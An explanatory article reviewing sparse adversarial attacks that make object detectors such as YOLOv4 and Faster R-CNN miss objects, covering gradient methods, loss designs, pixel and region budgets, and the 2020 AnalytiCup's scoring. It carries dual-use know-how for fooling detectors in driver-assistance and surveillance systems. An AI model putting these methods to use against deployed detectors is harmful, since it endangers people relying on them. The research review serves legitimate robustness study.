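# Adversarial attacks on object detectors that change few pixels in few connected regions

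## Object detectors, adversarial perturbations and ways to count changed pixels

An object detector is a program, today almost always a neural network, that finds the objects in an image, draws a rectangular box around each and labels each one, for example as "person" or "car". An image classifier gives one label to the whole image. Driver-assistance systems, robots and surveillance cameras rely on detectors. Researchers have known since 2013 that altering an image in the right way can make a classifier fail even though people still read the image correctly, and by 2017 they had shown the same for detectors.

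Early attacks on detectors mostly spread a faint change over the whole image. A sparse attack changes only a small share of the pixels but can change them by any amount. A stricter version also requires the changed pixels to form only a few connected regions. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *To Make Yourself Invisible with Adversarial Semantic Contours*, argue that this setting is more realistic because an attacker in the physical world can usually disturb only a limited area of a scene.

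### One image through a detector

*Convolutional Neural Networks for Real-Time Localization and Classification in Feedback Digital Microscopy* (2020) uses a small detector from the YOLO ("You Only Look Once") family. Its layers turn an image of 416 by 416 pixels into a feature map, a grid of 13 by 13 positions that each hold a list of numbers summarising the surrounding part of the image. Each position corresponds to a cell of 32 by 32 pixels. The network predicts five boxes at each position, which makes 845 candidate boxes even when the image contains no objects. Each candidate has a location, a size, a confidence and a probability for each class.

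In *You Only Look Once*, Redmon, Divvala and colleagues (2015) defined a predicted box's confidence as the probability that the box contains an object, multiplied by the intersection over union (IoU) of the predicted box and the true one. IoU is the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Two boxes of 100 by 100 pixels, one shifted 20 pixels sideways, share 8,000 pixels and together cover 12,000, so their IoU is 0.67. After training, the network has no true box to compare with, so the confidence it outputs is an estimate of that product.

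Two filters then reduce the 845 candidates. The detector first discards every box whose confidence is below a threshold, typically 0.6 in this example. Several of the remaining boxes usually surround the same object, so non-maximum suppression (NMS) removes the duplicates. It keeps the box with the highest confidence, deletes every box that overlaps it by more than a set IoU (here 0.45), and repeats this with the next most confident box that remains. Of the two shifted boxes above, NMS would keep only the more confident one. The detector outputs the boxes that remain after both filters.

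The operator chooses the confidence threshold, which affects how far an attack must lower a box's score to hide it. In the AnalytiCup, a 2020 competition in attacking detectors, the YOLOv4 model reported boxes above 0.5 and the Faster R-CNN model reported boxes above 0.3, according to *Fooling Object Detectors* (Zhang, Wang and Ruan, 2020). If an attack lowered a box's score to 0.4, YOLOv4 would omit the box but Faster R-CNN would still report it.

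### One-stage, two-stage and transformer detectors

One-stage detectors go straight from feature map to final boxes. The original YOLO used a 7 by 7 grid of cells with two boxes each, 98 in all. In the same year, *SSD* (Liu, Anguelov and colleagues, 2015) introduced a detector that takes boxes from several feature maps, with small boxes on the finer maps and large boxes on the coarser ones. Its standard version produces 8,732 boxes per image, according to *Convolutional Neural Networks for Aerial Multi-Label Pedestrian Detection* (2018). *YOLOv4* (Bochkovskiy, Wang and Liao, 2020) keeps the one-stage design and adds a "neck", a set of layers that merges feature maps from different depths of the network before the network predicts boxes.

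Two-stage detectors first propose regions that might contain objects, then classify them. The best-known is *Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015). An image of 1000 by 600 pixels yields a feature map of about 60 by 40 positions, each with nine reference boxes, or anchors, in three sizes and three shapes, for a total of roughly 20,000. A region proposal network scores each anchor as "object or not" and adjusts its edges. NMS at an IoU of 0.7 leaves about 2,000 proposals, and the top 300 go on to the second stage when the detector is in use. There, a pooling layer condenses the part of the feature map under each proposal to a small grid of fixed size, and further layers assign a class and refine the box. Faster R-CNN includes background as a class, and it reports a box when the highest-scoring class is not background and its score passes the threshold. It has no separate confidence output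 like YOLO's.

*End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (Carion, Massa and colleagues, 2020) introduced DETR, the "detection transformer", which uses neither anchors nor NMS. A conventional network first shrinks the image to a feature map 1/32 as wide and high. A transformer, the architecture behind modern language models, then lets every position in the map exchange information with every other. The model has 100 output slots, each of which yields either one box with a class or "no object". Training pairs each real object with exactly one slot, which discourages duplicate boxes. When Carion and colleagues added NMS to check this, it improved the output of the first decoder layer but slightly lowered accuracy after the last layers, because it deleted correct boxes.

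These designs have changed since 2020. In *Ultralytics YOLO26*, Jocher, Qiu and colleagues (2026) divide recent detectors into three main groups: the continuing YOLO line (YOLOv8, YOLO11, YOLO26), faster descendants of DETR (RT-DETR, D-FINE, DEIM, RF-DETR), and open-vocabulary detectors such as Grounding DINO and YOLO-World, which search for whatever a user names in text. They call YOLO the most widely deployed real-time detector in industry, though they work for the company that makes several of its versions. They also say that most convolutional detectors still use NMS. YOLOv10 showed how to drop it by training a second output branch that gives one box per object, and YOLO26 takes the same approach. A February 2026 review, *A Study on Real-time Object Detection using Deep Learning*, still lists Faster R-CNN as a leading choice where accuracy matters most.

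YOLOv4 is several generations old in a series still being developed, and DETR is more a predecessor of current models than a current model itself. On COCO, the standard collection of everyday photographs for testing detectors, YOLOv4's developers reported an average precision of 43.5 out of 100, and the YOLO26 models range from 40.9 to 57.5. These figures are for unaltered photographs and don't measure how well either model withstands attacks.

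### Stride and receptive field

The stride of a feature map is the distance in input pixels between two neighbouring positions. It is 16 for the Faster R-CNN described above and 32 for DETR. The receptive field of a position is the area of the input image that can affect its value, and it is normally much wider than the stride. A layer with filters k pixels wide widens the receptive field by (k − 1) times the stride of the layer's input. For example, if the first layer has filters 3 pixels wide and moves them two pixels at a time, its receptive field is 3 pixels wide, and a second layer with filters of the same width has a receptive field 3 + 2 × 2 = 7 pixels wide.

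Deep networks stack many layers, so each output position can depend on a large area of the image, called its receptive field. Ren and colleagues give receptive fields of 171 and 228 pixels for the two networks they used. With a field of 228 pixels and a stride of 16, a pixel in the middle of the image lies in the receptive fields of about 14 by 14 positions, and so can affect about 1,800 anchors. For YOLOv4's backbone, Bochkovskiy and colleagues give a receptive field of 725 by 725 pixels, larger than the 512 by 512 input image. In DETR, attention connects every position to the whole image. A few changed pixels can therefore affect many candidate boxes, including boxes that do not contain them, but the receptive field does not determine how strong the effect is.

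Resizing spreads the effect a little further. Zhang and colleagues enlarged the competition images from 500 by 500 pixels to 608 by 608 for YOLOv4 and 800 by 800 for Faster R-CNN, using interpolation that blends neighbouring pixels. A change counted as one pixel in the original image may therefore alter several pixels in the detector's input.

### Adversarial perturbations and how to compute them

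An adversarial perturbation δ is a set of changes that, added to an image x, makes a network f give a wrong output. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2022) writes the condition as f(x + δ) ≠ f(x), with the size of δ held below a limit ε. The survey also describes the noise as invisible to people, which fits a faint change over the whole image but often not a sparse attack, whose pixels may turn from black to white.

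Most methods find δ using the gradient of a loss L, a single number that the attacker wants to increase. The gradient gives the rate at which L changes as each colour value in the image increases. An attacker who has the network's weights can compute the gradient for all pixels in one backward pass.

The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced, takes one step and uses only the sign of each entry of the gradient:

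x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x))

Suppose a pixel has red, green and blue values of 0.50, 0.20 and 0.98 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the gradient there is (0.003, −1.7, 0.4) and ε is 16/255, about 0.063, red rises to 0.563 and green falls to 0.137. Blue would reach 1.043, so the attacker clips it to the maximum of 1. Red and green change by the same amount, although red's gradient is several hundred times smaller.

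Projected gradient descent (PGD), in the form that Madry and colleagues made standard, repeats smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient each time:

x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = Π( x⁽ᵗ⁾ + α · sign(∇L(x⁽ᵗ⁾)) )

Π stands for projection, which moves the result to the nearest image that the rules allow. Where the rules cap the change per value at ε, projection means cutting each change back to between −ε and +ε and then clipping to the range from 0 to 1. (The name says descent because one can equally well lower the negative of L.)

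A sparse attack replaces the cap with a mask M, a grid with a one at each pixel the attack may change and a zero elsewhere. After every step, the attacker multiplies δ by M to remove all changes outside the mask, then clips x + δ to the valid range. Zhang and colleagues used this method in their 2020 attack, with 40 steps of 16/255. Sixteen such steps are enough to take a value from black to white, so the step size barely limits the changes within the mask. The paper's clipping formula has its minimum and maximum swapped, and implementing it as written would turn the entire image white.

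### Three ways to measure a change

The limit on δ needs a measure of size, and three are in common use. The L-infinity norm is the largest single change, the L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and the L0 norm is the number of entries that changed at all. On a strip of four grey pixels they can rank the same two perturbations in opposite order:

| Change to the four pixels | L-infinity | L2 | L0 |
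|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06, −0.06, 0.06, 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 4 |
| 0.9, 0, 0, −0.4 | 0.9 | 0.98 | 2 |

The faint change meets an L-infinity limit of 0.1 but not a limit of two changed pixels, while the strong change meets only the second limit. L0 is not strictly a norm, because doubling every change leaves the count of changed pixels the same. For the same reason, limiting the count does not keep the changes faint.

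Each pixel in a colour image holds three values, so counting changed pixels requires a convention. In their 2023 work on contours, Zhang and colleagues write the perturbation as δ = t ⊙ M, where the texture t holds three colour values per pixel, the mask M holds a single zero or one per pixel, and ⊙ multiplies them pixel by pixel. Their limit applies only to M, so a changed pixel counts once whether the attack alters one colour channel or all three. L0 has this meaning from here on.

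### When pixels count as connected

A region limit adds a second count, and this one depends on what "connected" means. Under 4-connectivity a pixel touches only the neighbours above, below, left and right. Under 8-connectivity it also touches the four diagonal neighbours. A region is a set of marked pixels in which every pixel can reach every other through such contacts. In this 5 by 5 mask seven pixels carry a one:

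```
1 0 0 0 1
0 1 0 1 0
0 0 1 0 0
0 0 0 0 0
1 1 0 0 0
```

The five pixels of the V meet only at their corners. Under 4-connectivity, each is a separate region, so the mask has six regions, including the pair at the bottom left. Under 8-connectivity, the V is one region, so the mask has two regions. The L0 count is seven in both cases.

The AnalytiCup counted 8-connected regions, in which pixels that touch only at a corner are connected. This favours thin slanting lines, since a diagonal of 100 pixels counts as one region instead of 100. A region's size doesn't affect the count, so a line across the entire image counts the same as a single dot.

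### What the attacker knows

The discussion of gradients above assumes a white-box attack, in which the attacker has the detector's weights and can differentiate through it. In a black-box attack, the attacker has neither weights nor gradients. Wang and colleagues name two ways to attack without them. If the attacker can query the detector, they can try many perturbations and use the results to improve them, for instance with a genetic algorithm. They can also compute the perturbation on a detector they do have and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on a target detector that wasn't used to compute it.

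Transfer is uncertain because a perturbation can fit the peculiarities of the model it was computed on. In the final stage of the 2020 competition, Zhang and colleagues flipped and cropped the images while computing their perturbations, so that the result would depend less on the two detectors they had. They reported one overall competition score but did not compare results with and without the flips and crops, so the benefit of that step is unknown.

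## What an attack on a detector has to change

To make a classifier fail, an attacker needs one wrong class to overtake the right one. If f_j is the score of class j and y is the true class, the attack succeeds as soon as f_j(x + δ) > f_y(x + δ) for any single j other than y. Hiding the contents of an image from a detector is harder. With s_i for the score of candidate box i and τ for the confidence threshold, the attacker needs

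max_i s_i(x + δ) < τ

which means that every candidate has to end up below the threshold. If 19,999 boxes out of 20,000 do and one stays above it, the detector still reports an object.

Most candidates lie on background and already score low. Boxes around the same object also depend on much the same pixels, so one change can lower many of their scores together. But NMS hides some of the boxes that an attack has to suppress. Suppose a detector outputs a single box around a dog at 0.9, after NMS has deleted two neighbours at 0.85 and 0.7. If an attack lowers only the first box, to 0.4, the detector still finds the dog, because no stronger box now overlaps the one at 0.85 and NMS keeps it. *Towards Generic and Controllable Attacks Against Object Detection* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes this as an instability in which a new box can appear, from one iteration to the next, around an object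 whose previous box the attack has just suppressed. Its method therefore works on the detector's candidates before NMS.

### Hiding, mislabelling, shifting and inventing objects

A vanishing attack stops the detector from reporting the target object, or any object at all. A mislabelling attack leaves the box in place but gives it the wrong class. An early example of mislabelling is DAG (Dense Adversary Generation, 2017), which treats each proposed box as a small classification problem and changes its label (Pham, Vuong and colleagues, *Distortion-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Bounding Boxes of Object Detectors*, 2024). For Faster R-CNN, the two goals nearly coincide because a box relabelled as background disappears.

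A box-shifting attack leaves the class unchanged and moves or resizes the box until it no longer fits the object. The fourth goal is to make the detector report objects that aren't there. Li and colleagues cite Daedalus, an attack that defeats NMS so that the detector outputs many false boxes. False boxes can also slow the detector, which is the goal in Chen (2024), *Overload Latency Attacks on Object Detection for Edge Devices*. NMS may have to compare every pair of boxes that pass the threshold, so 100 boxes need at most 4,950 comparisons, but 10,000 boxes can need about 50 million.

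The goals need different measures of success. Many studies report mean average precision (mAP), an accuracy score averaged over all classes. Wrong labels and badly placed boxes lower mAP just as missing boxes do, so a detector can have an mAP near zero and still fill an image with confidently reported boxes, all of them wrong. *RPAttack* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) criticizes earlier work on this point, and argues that lowering mAP is much easier than hiding every object.

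### Why a classifier patch failed, and how DPatch responded

In 2017 researchers at Google published a patch that makes a classifier give a chosen answer, such as "toaster", wherever the patch lies in the picture. In *DPATCH*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2018) pasted this patch into scenes with several objects, and Faster R-CNN still located and labelled the objects correctly. They attribute this to the number of targets. A classifier gives one answer for the whole image, so a conspicuous enough patch can outweigh the rest of the image. Faster R-CNN scores about 20,000 regions, and a strong "toaster" response in the patch's region does not stop it from finding a person in another region.

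Their own patch, DPatch, attacks the location and the class of boxes together. In the targeted version they paste the patch into a training image and replace the correct answers with a false one, in which the patch is the only object and has its own position, width, height and a class of the attacker's choice. They then compute the detector's ordinary training loss against this false answer and use the gradient to update the patch, leaving the detector's weights as they are. Written out, they look for the patch P that minimises

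E[ L(A(x, s, P); y_t, B_t) ]

where A pastes P into image x at position s, y_t and B_t are the false class and box, and E is the average over images and positions. The untargeted version maximises the same loss against the true classes and boxes.

On the Pascal VOC 2007 test images, a 20 by 20 pixel DPatch with the target class "tv" cut the mAP of Faster R-CNN from 75.10 to 0.98 after about 200,000 training iterations. The patch sat in the top left corner, where it usually covered none of the objects that the detector missed. A patch trained on YOLO reduced Faster R-CNN's mAP to 1.72, and one trained on Faster R-CNN reduced YOLO's to 0.02. DPatch can be called a black-box attack only because patches transfer between detectors in this way, since training a patch still requires the gradients of some detector.

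Some of Liu and colleagues' figures for the untargeted patch are inconsistent. They write that it reduces both detectors to an mAP of 0, but their table gives 2.90 for Faster R-CNN. The table gives 0.00 for YOLO, but the 20 class results beside it average 3.4. Whichever figures are correct, both detectors retain very little accuracy.

A targeted DPatch is meant to make the detector report the patch, so it is not a vanishing attack. In the four example images for the "tv" patch, Faster R-CNN reported it with a probability of 0.997 or higher. The patch is also a solid square, and a single patch has to work on every image. Huang and colleagues criticise DPatch's 200,000 iterations and need only 2,000 on the same dataset, but they compute a new perturbation for each image, so the two counts are for different tasks.

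### Twenty thousand candidates or a hundred thousand

Bao (2020) gives a much larger number for the same family of detectors in *Sparse Adversarial Attack to Object Detection*. He writes that Faster R-CNN typically generates more than 100,000 proposals, over ten times as many as YOLOv4, and that this makes it hard to hide all objects with few pixels.

Both figures can be right, because the detectors differ. The 20,000 fits the anchor count of the original design. Bao's Faster R-CNN adds a feature pyramid network (FPN), which lets it predict from several feature maps of different strides. He doesn't show how he got his number, but the usual FPN settings lead to it. With strides of 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64, the contest's 800 by 800 pixel input gives square maps 200, 100, 50, 25 and 13 positions wide. These maps have 53,294 positions in total, and three anchors at each position make 159,882 anchors.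 A similar count for YOLOv4 at 608 by 608 pixels gives 22,743 boxes, so the ratio is probably nearer seven than ten.

Both figures count anchors, but the detector computes class probabilities only for the few hundred or few thousand proposals that reach the second stage. An attack on these probabilities therefore deals with far fewer than a hundred thousand boxes. The other boxes still matter, because they can take the place of the leading proposals in the second stage if the attack lowers those proposals' scores.

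The number of proposals is only one of three explanations for why Faster R-CNN proved harder to attack than YOLOv4 in the 2020 AnalytiCup. Wu, Dai and Xia (2020), in *DPAttack*, point to Faster R-CNN's finest feature map, which has a stride of 4, compared with 32 for YOLOv4's coarsest. They infer that Faster R-CNN's features have smaller receptive fields, and add that its pooling layer weighs all features in a proposal equally, which dilutes a local change. The inference about receptive fields is doubtful because an FPN also feeds information from its deep layers, which have wide receptive fields, back into the fine maps. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the lower confidence threshold of the contest's Faster R-CNN. Nobody in the contest varied one of these factors while holding the others fixed. The easiest test would have been to run both detectors at the same threshold.

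### Loss functions for hiding boxes

The vanishing condition depends on a maximum over thousands of boxes, while the gradient methods in these attacks work by raising or lowering a single number. The contest entries and RPAttack derive that number from the condition in different ways.

For YOLOv4, Bao minimises the highest confidence in the image:

L = max over c, b of conf(c, b)

where c runs over the classes and b over the boxes. This matches the goal exactly, but at each step the gradient comes from one box. Once that box has dropped below the runner-up, the runner-up becomes the target, and nothing prevents the first from rising again in the meantime.

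His loss for Faster R-CNN has two terms, with P(c, b) for the probability of object class c in box b:

L = α₁ · max P(c, b) + α₂ · (1/N) Σ_b max_c P(c, b)

In the first phase, α₁ is 1 and α₂ is 0, so the attack again targets the single strongest box. Bao reports that this rarely worked, and he attributes the failures to his rough choice of pixel positions. In the second phase, he set α₁ to 0 and α₂ to 1, which lowers the average over all N boxes. This gives up the strict goal of hiding every box, since the average can fall a long way while one box stays visible. The change suited the contest, which gave partial credit for hiding some of the boxes.

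Wu and colleagues use a hinge, a function that is zero up to a certain point and rises in a straight line after it:

L = Σ_i Σ_c max(0, f_i^c − t)

Here f_i^c is the score of class c in box i and t is the threshold. A box that scores below t adds nothing to the sum, so the attack targets only the boxes that the detector still reports. If the changes happen to lift a background box above t, that box enters the sum at the next step and the attack tries to lower its score too. The loop ends when no box scores above t.

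HNM-PGD, the masked attack that Zhang and colleagues entered in the contest, uses logarithms. For YOLOv4 the loss is Σ log z_i, where z_i is the confidence of box i, and the attack has to lower it. For Faster R-CNN the attack raises

L = z_bg − log Σ_j exp(z_j)

where z_bg is the network's raw score for background and j runs over all classes. This expression equals the logarithm of the background probability.

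In *Efficient Warm Restart Adversarial Attack for Object Detection*, the contest winners Liu, Zhu and Huang (2020) multiply each confidence by a weight that depends on the interval it falls into. For YOLOv4 the weight is 0.01 up to a confidence of 0.2, then 0.1 up to 0.3, 1 up to 0.4 and 10 up to 0.5. For Faster R-CNN the same four weights apply up to 0.1, 0.15, 0.2 and 0.3. The loss has a minus sign in front, so the attack lowers the confidences by raising the loss.

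RPAttack lowers the mean squared confidence of k boxes, (1/k) Σ c_i². Huang and colleagues write the loss as the negative of this mean and maximize it.

For example, a detector with a threshold of 0.5 that produces three boxes with confidences of 0.9, 0.55 and 0.2 reports the first two. The weight a loss gives a box is the rate at which the loss changes with that box's confidence. This is 1/z for log z and 2c/k for the mean square. For the losses that use class probabilities, the table assumes a single object class, so a box at 0.9 has a background probability of 0.1.

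| Loss | Box at 0.9 | Box at 0.55 | Box at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum confidence (Bao) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean over boxes (Bao, second phase) | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Hinge at 0.5 (DPAttack) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Logarithm of confidence, all boxes (HNM-PGD) | 1.11 | 1.82 | 5.00 |
| Logarithm of confidence, boxes above 0.3 only (HNM-PGD) | 1.11 | 1.82 | 0 |
| Logarithm of background probability (HNM-PGD) | 10 | 2.22 | 1.25 |
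| Interval weights, top weight extended upwards (2020 winner) | 10 | 10 | 0.01 |
| Mean squared confidence (RPAttack) | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.13 |

All these attacks step by the sign of the gradient, so multiplying a whole loss by ten doesn't change the step. Only the proportions within a row matter, unless the attacker adds the loss to another one, as most of the entrants did with their two detectors.

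Without a filter, the logarithm gives the most weight to the box that is already hidden, which can make the attack change a pixel in the wrong direction. Suppose that raising one colour value lowers the confidence of the 0.9 box at a rate of 3 and raises that of the 0.2 box at a rate of 1. Under the hinge, the loss changes at a rate of −3, so the attack raises the value and the visible box gets weaker. Under the unfiltered logarithm, the rate is −3 × 1.11 + 1 × 5.00 = +1.67, so the attack lowers the value and the visible box gets stronger. The problem would be far worse with thousands of background boxes, whose near-zero confidences would each get a very large weight.

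Zhang and colleagues avoid most of this by computing the loss only on boxes that score above 0.3 for YOLOv4 and 0.1 for Faster R-CNN. Even then, the logarithm puts more weight on the weaker of the two visible boxes. Their loss for Faster R-CNN instead puts most weight on the strongest box. They could have done the same on YOLOv4 by increasing log(1 − z), whose weights are again 10, 2.22 and 1.25.

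The table leaves out the sigmoid, the S-shaped function YOLO uses to turn a raw score into a confidence between 0 and 1. The curve is nearly flat at both ends. Its slope at confidence c is c(1 − c), which is 0.09 for the box at 0.9 and 0.25 for the box at 0.55. The hinge's gradient with respect to the raw score is therefore almost three times as large for the weaker box, and it is close to zero for a box at 0.99. The squared loss has the same problem to a lesser degree, with gradients of 0.27 for the box at 0.55 and 0.16 for the box at 0.9, before division by k. With log(1 − z), the size of the gradient equals the confidence, so the strongest box remains the main target.

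In theory, a loss that still acts strongly on confident boxes and ignores hidden ones looks best, but no experiment has confirmed this. In the contest, the entry using interval weights came first, the hinge second, Bao's maximum fourth and the logarithm seventeenth. Those four entries also chose their pixels in different ways, so the ranking can't separate the effect of the loss from the effect of the mask.

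### Two formulas that cannot be right as printed

The formula for HNM-PGD's YOLOv4 loss lacks a minus sign. Zhang and colleagues derive the loss from binary cross-entropy, the usual loss for a yes-or-no output, which is −log z for a box with confidence z when the correct answer is "yes". Raising −log z drives z towards 0, as a vanishing attack should. But the paper gives the loss as Σ log z, and its algorithm raises the loss by adding the sign of the gradient at each step, so a program that followed both would push every confidence towards 1. The version in the workshop proceedings has the same formula. The attack earned points in the contest, which it could do only by removing boxes, so the program most likely had the correct sign.

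The winner's weights have a more serious gap. They end at 0.5 for YOLOv4 and 0.3 for Faster R-CNN, the thresholds above which the two detectors report a box. Taken literally, this leaves the loss undefined for every box that the attack needs to hide. Liu, Zhu and Huang say that they use four intervals and that a higher confidence gets a larger weight, so the last interval is presumably open at the top and every reported box gets a weight of 10. The table above follows that reading. For YOLOv4, the weight of 10 between 0.4 and 0.5 then keeps lowering the confidence of boxes that have just fallen below the threshold.

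### Objects and detectors that fall at different speeds

An image usually holds several objects, and an attack doesn't make them all disappear at the same time. Liu, Zhu and Huang noticed in preliminary tests, for which they give no figures, that the loss for some objects changes a great deal in the first steps while the loss for others barely changes until later. This is a bigger problem for an attack limited to a few pixels than for one that may alter the whole image. If the limited attack picks its pixels from the first gradient, most go to the objects that respond early and few are left for the others. The paper's remedy, the "warm restart" of its title, is to feed the altered image back into both detectors, compute a new gradient and choose further pixels from it, up to about ten times or until the score stops improving.

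Summing the loss over boxes also biases the attack toward objects with more boxes above the threshold. If 40 such boxes surround one object and two surround another, the hinge loss gives the first object 20 times the total weight of the second. To correct this, Li and colleagues assign each object the same number of boxes. They choose some for their overlap with the true object and others for their high class scores, then find the current boxes that best match these original choices at every iteration. This also keeps the attack stable when boxes vanish and reappear.

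The attack uses losses for shape, location and class at once. The gradients of these losses can point in different directions at the same pixel, so a change that shrinks a box may strengthen its class score. To address this, the attack gives all three losses the same aim, which is to make a box resemble background. It spreads a faint change over the objects and doesn't limit the number of pixels, but the problem of uneven attention doesn't depend on either property.

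The same imbalance arises between two detectors. Bao simply added his two losses and reported good results without tuning their weights. Huang and colleagues multiply each detector's step by

w_i = max(1, D_i(x*) − D_i(x))

where D_i counts the objects that detector i finds, x is the original image and x* the altered one. As printed, this does almost nothing. A successful attack makes D_i(x*) smaller than D_i(x), the difference is negative, and the weight stays at 1. It would exceed 1 only if the attack had created at least two extra objects. Their own test fits a small effect: with the region limit in force, balancing moved the overall score from 3.348 to 3.351 on a scale that ends at 4.

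Yan, Xiang and colleagues (2026) also address this problem in *A Transferable Adversarial Patch Generation Method for Object Detection*. They argue that fixed weights can't balance an attack on several detectors, because each detector has different weak spots and responds at a different rate. Their method adjusts the weights during the attack using two factors, one based on overall progress across all detectors and the other on how each detector is converging. They report better transfer to other detectors in both digital and physical tests. Their perturbation is a patch, so it is closer to DPatch's than to the scattered lines in the contest entries.

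### Resizing and rounding

The attacker changes the original image, but the detector runs on an enlarged copy. The AnalytiCup's 2% budget let attackers change 5,000 pixels in the original, and each corresponded to 2.56 pixels in Faster R-CNN's input. Computing a perturbation at the larger size and then shrinking it would blur the changes and spread some of them outside the mask.

An attack can account for resizing by treating it as the first layer of the network. Bilinear interpolation computes each input pixel as a weighted average of nearby original pixels, so the gradient can pass back through it with the same weights. For example, take two neighbouring pixels, *a* and *b*, which resizing turns into three: *a*, (*a* + *b*)/2 and *b*. Suppose the derivatives of the loss with respect to these three values are 1, −4 and 1. An attack that ignored the resizing would use only the first derivative,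 1, for *a*. The true derivative is 1 + ½ × (−4) = −1, because *a* also makes up half of the middle pixel, so a sign step using 1 would move *a* in the wrong direction.

Bao's attack and the one by Zhang and colleagues both include the resizing in their gradients. Zhang and colleagues found that their differentiable version only approximates the resizing in the contest's software, so a box that scored 0.49 in their computation might have scored 0.51 in the official one. They therefore lowered the minimum scores in their loss to 0.3 and 0.1. The loss then ignores boxes that score well below the detection threshold but still lowers the scores of those close to it. The hinge in DPAttack has no such margin unless the attacker sets t below the real threshold.

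Image files cause a smaller error of the same kind. They normally store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so an attack that works with fractions must round its result. A value of 100 that rises by 0.05 on the scale from 0 to 1 becomes 112.75, which the file stores as 113. Bao avoids this by making every step a whole multiple of 1/255, starting with large steps for speed and ending with small ones for precision. If the image starts with whole values, they stay whole, even after clipping to the valid range. HNM-PGD also uses such steps, 16/255 or 4/255, but it starts from random changes, which bring back the rounding error unless they are also whole multiples of 1/255.

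### Attack objectives since 2024

Several newer attacks go back to using the detector's own training loss, so the attacker doesn't have to design a new loss for each model. Pham and colleagues add up the losses for location, objectness (whether a box holds any object) and class, and change the image to increase the sum. At every iteration they run the detector again and alter only the pixels inside the boxes it still finds. They stop when no box is left or when the image has changed too much. Their steps depend on the size of the gradient as well as its sign. They tested the method on YOLOv8, Faster R-CNN, RetinaNet and a Swin Transformer detector, and claim success rates of up to 100% with white-box access and up to 98% without it.

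Using the training loss as the attack's objective is convenient, but it makes the goal vaguer. The loss rises when an object disappears, but also when its label changes, its box moves, or the detector finds something in empty sky. An attacker who wants the detector to output nothing and may change only 2% of the pixels has too few to use any on the other three effects.

Transformer detectors are another reason to look for general attack objectives, since DETR has no anchors, region proposals or NMS to target. *Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers* (Yahn, 2025) proposes AFOG, an attack that works on both transformer and convolutional detectors. It learns a map of the image regions where changes do the most damage and updates that map together with the perturbation. The map improved the attack by up to 30.6% over versions without it. AFOG is designed to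 make faint changes, with no limit on the number of pixels, but learning where to concentrate them is similar to the problem a sparse attack has to solve.

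## The two limits and how attacks under them are scored

Most of the attacks described so far share a pixel budget and a region limit because they were built for the same contest, the Alibaba-Tsinghua Adversarial Challenge on Object Detection. Dimitrov and Zhu (2021), in *Proceedings of the CIKM AnalytiCup 2020*, list it as one of two challenges at the 2020 Conference on Information and Knowledge Management (CIKM).

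The organisers supplied about 1,000 photographs from COCO, resized to 500 by 500 pixels, and asked for altered versions in which a detector would find nothing. An entry could change at most 2% of the pixels in each image (5,000 of 250,000), in at most ten 8-connected regions. The rules did not limit how much each pixel could change. Five thousand pixels are enough for one square about 71 pixels wide, or for ten one-pixel-thick lines across the full width of the image.

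Entrants had the weights of YOLOv4 and Faster R-CNN. The organisers also tested every entry on two unnamed detectors, where entrants could score only if their attacks transferred. In total, 1,701 teams took part. *DetDak* (FenHua, 2020), the code page of the seventh-placed team, describes the contest as the first in the world to combine known and hidden detectors in this way, and says that the photographs contain 20 classes of objects.

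### The score for one image and one detector

Each altered image received a separate score on each detector:

S = (2 − p/5000) · (1 − min(B, B′)/B)

Here p is the number of changed pixels, and B and B′ are the numbers of boxes the detector outputs for the original and altered images. The first factor falls from nearly 2 for a very small change to 1 at the full budget. The second is the share of boxes removed.

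An attack that changes 5,000 pixels and removes every box scores (2 − 1) × 1 = 1.0. One that removes every box with 1,000 pixels scores 1.8. An attack that changes 1,000 pixels and removes six boxes out of ten scores 1.8 × 0.6 = 1.08, which is still more than the first attack. Removing a seventh box would raise this score only if it took fewer than about 1,290 extra pixels.

Results from Wu and colleagues, who came second, show the same trade-off. On YOLOv4, one of their patterns hid everything in 100% of the test images, changed 1.54% of the pixels on average and scored 1,158 in total. A sparser pattern hid everything in only 75% of the images but changed just 0.45% of the pixels and scored 1,423. Both rates probably come from a small sample, perhaps 52 images, because all the rates they give for individual patterns are close to multiples of 1/52 (75% is 39/52). The scores are on the scale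 of the full 1,000 images.

The formula counts boxes and ignores their labels and positions. If an attack changes "dog" to "cat", or moves a box half off its object, B′ equals B and the score is zero. An attack that hides a dog but makes the detector report a false box elsewhere also scores zero. The minimum in the formula only prevents negative scores when an attack creates more boxes than it removes. Because B comes from the detector's own output, removing a mistaken detection raises the score as much as removing a correct one.

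The number of regions doesn't enter the formula either. According to the description on FenHua's page, fewer patches bring a higher score, but under the formula the entrants published, one region scores the same as ten with the same total number of pixels. The pixel budget also needs a separate rule, since the formula alone would give 0.8 to an attack that changed 6,000 pixels and removed every box. Huang and colleagues, who later used the same score for RPAttack, gave a score of zero to any image over the budget.

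### Totals over two detectors and over four

Each of the 1,000 images is worth at most 2 points per detector, so the maximum score is 2,000 for one detector and 8,000 for all four. No attack can quite reach the maximum, because it has to change some pixels. Some papers report the total over all four detectors, and others only the total over the two known ones. *Object Hider* (Zhao, Yan and Wei, 2020), which describes the seventh-placed entry, does not make clear which total it reports.

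| Attack | Detectors in the total | Total | Maximum | Share of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Zhu and Huang (1st) | four | 3,761 | 8,000 | 47% |
| Bao (4th) | four | 3,140 | 8,000 | 39% |
| Zhao and colleagues (7th) | probably four | 3,071 | 8,000 | 38% |
| Zhang and colleagues, HNM-PGD (17th) | four | 2,415 | 8,000 | 30% |
| Huang and colleagues, with the region limit (not an entry) | two known | 3,149 | 4,000 | 79% |
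| Wu and colleagues (2nd) | two known | 2,999 | 4,000 | 75% |
| Bao, known detectors only | two known | 2,784 | 4,000 | 70% |

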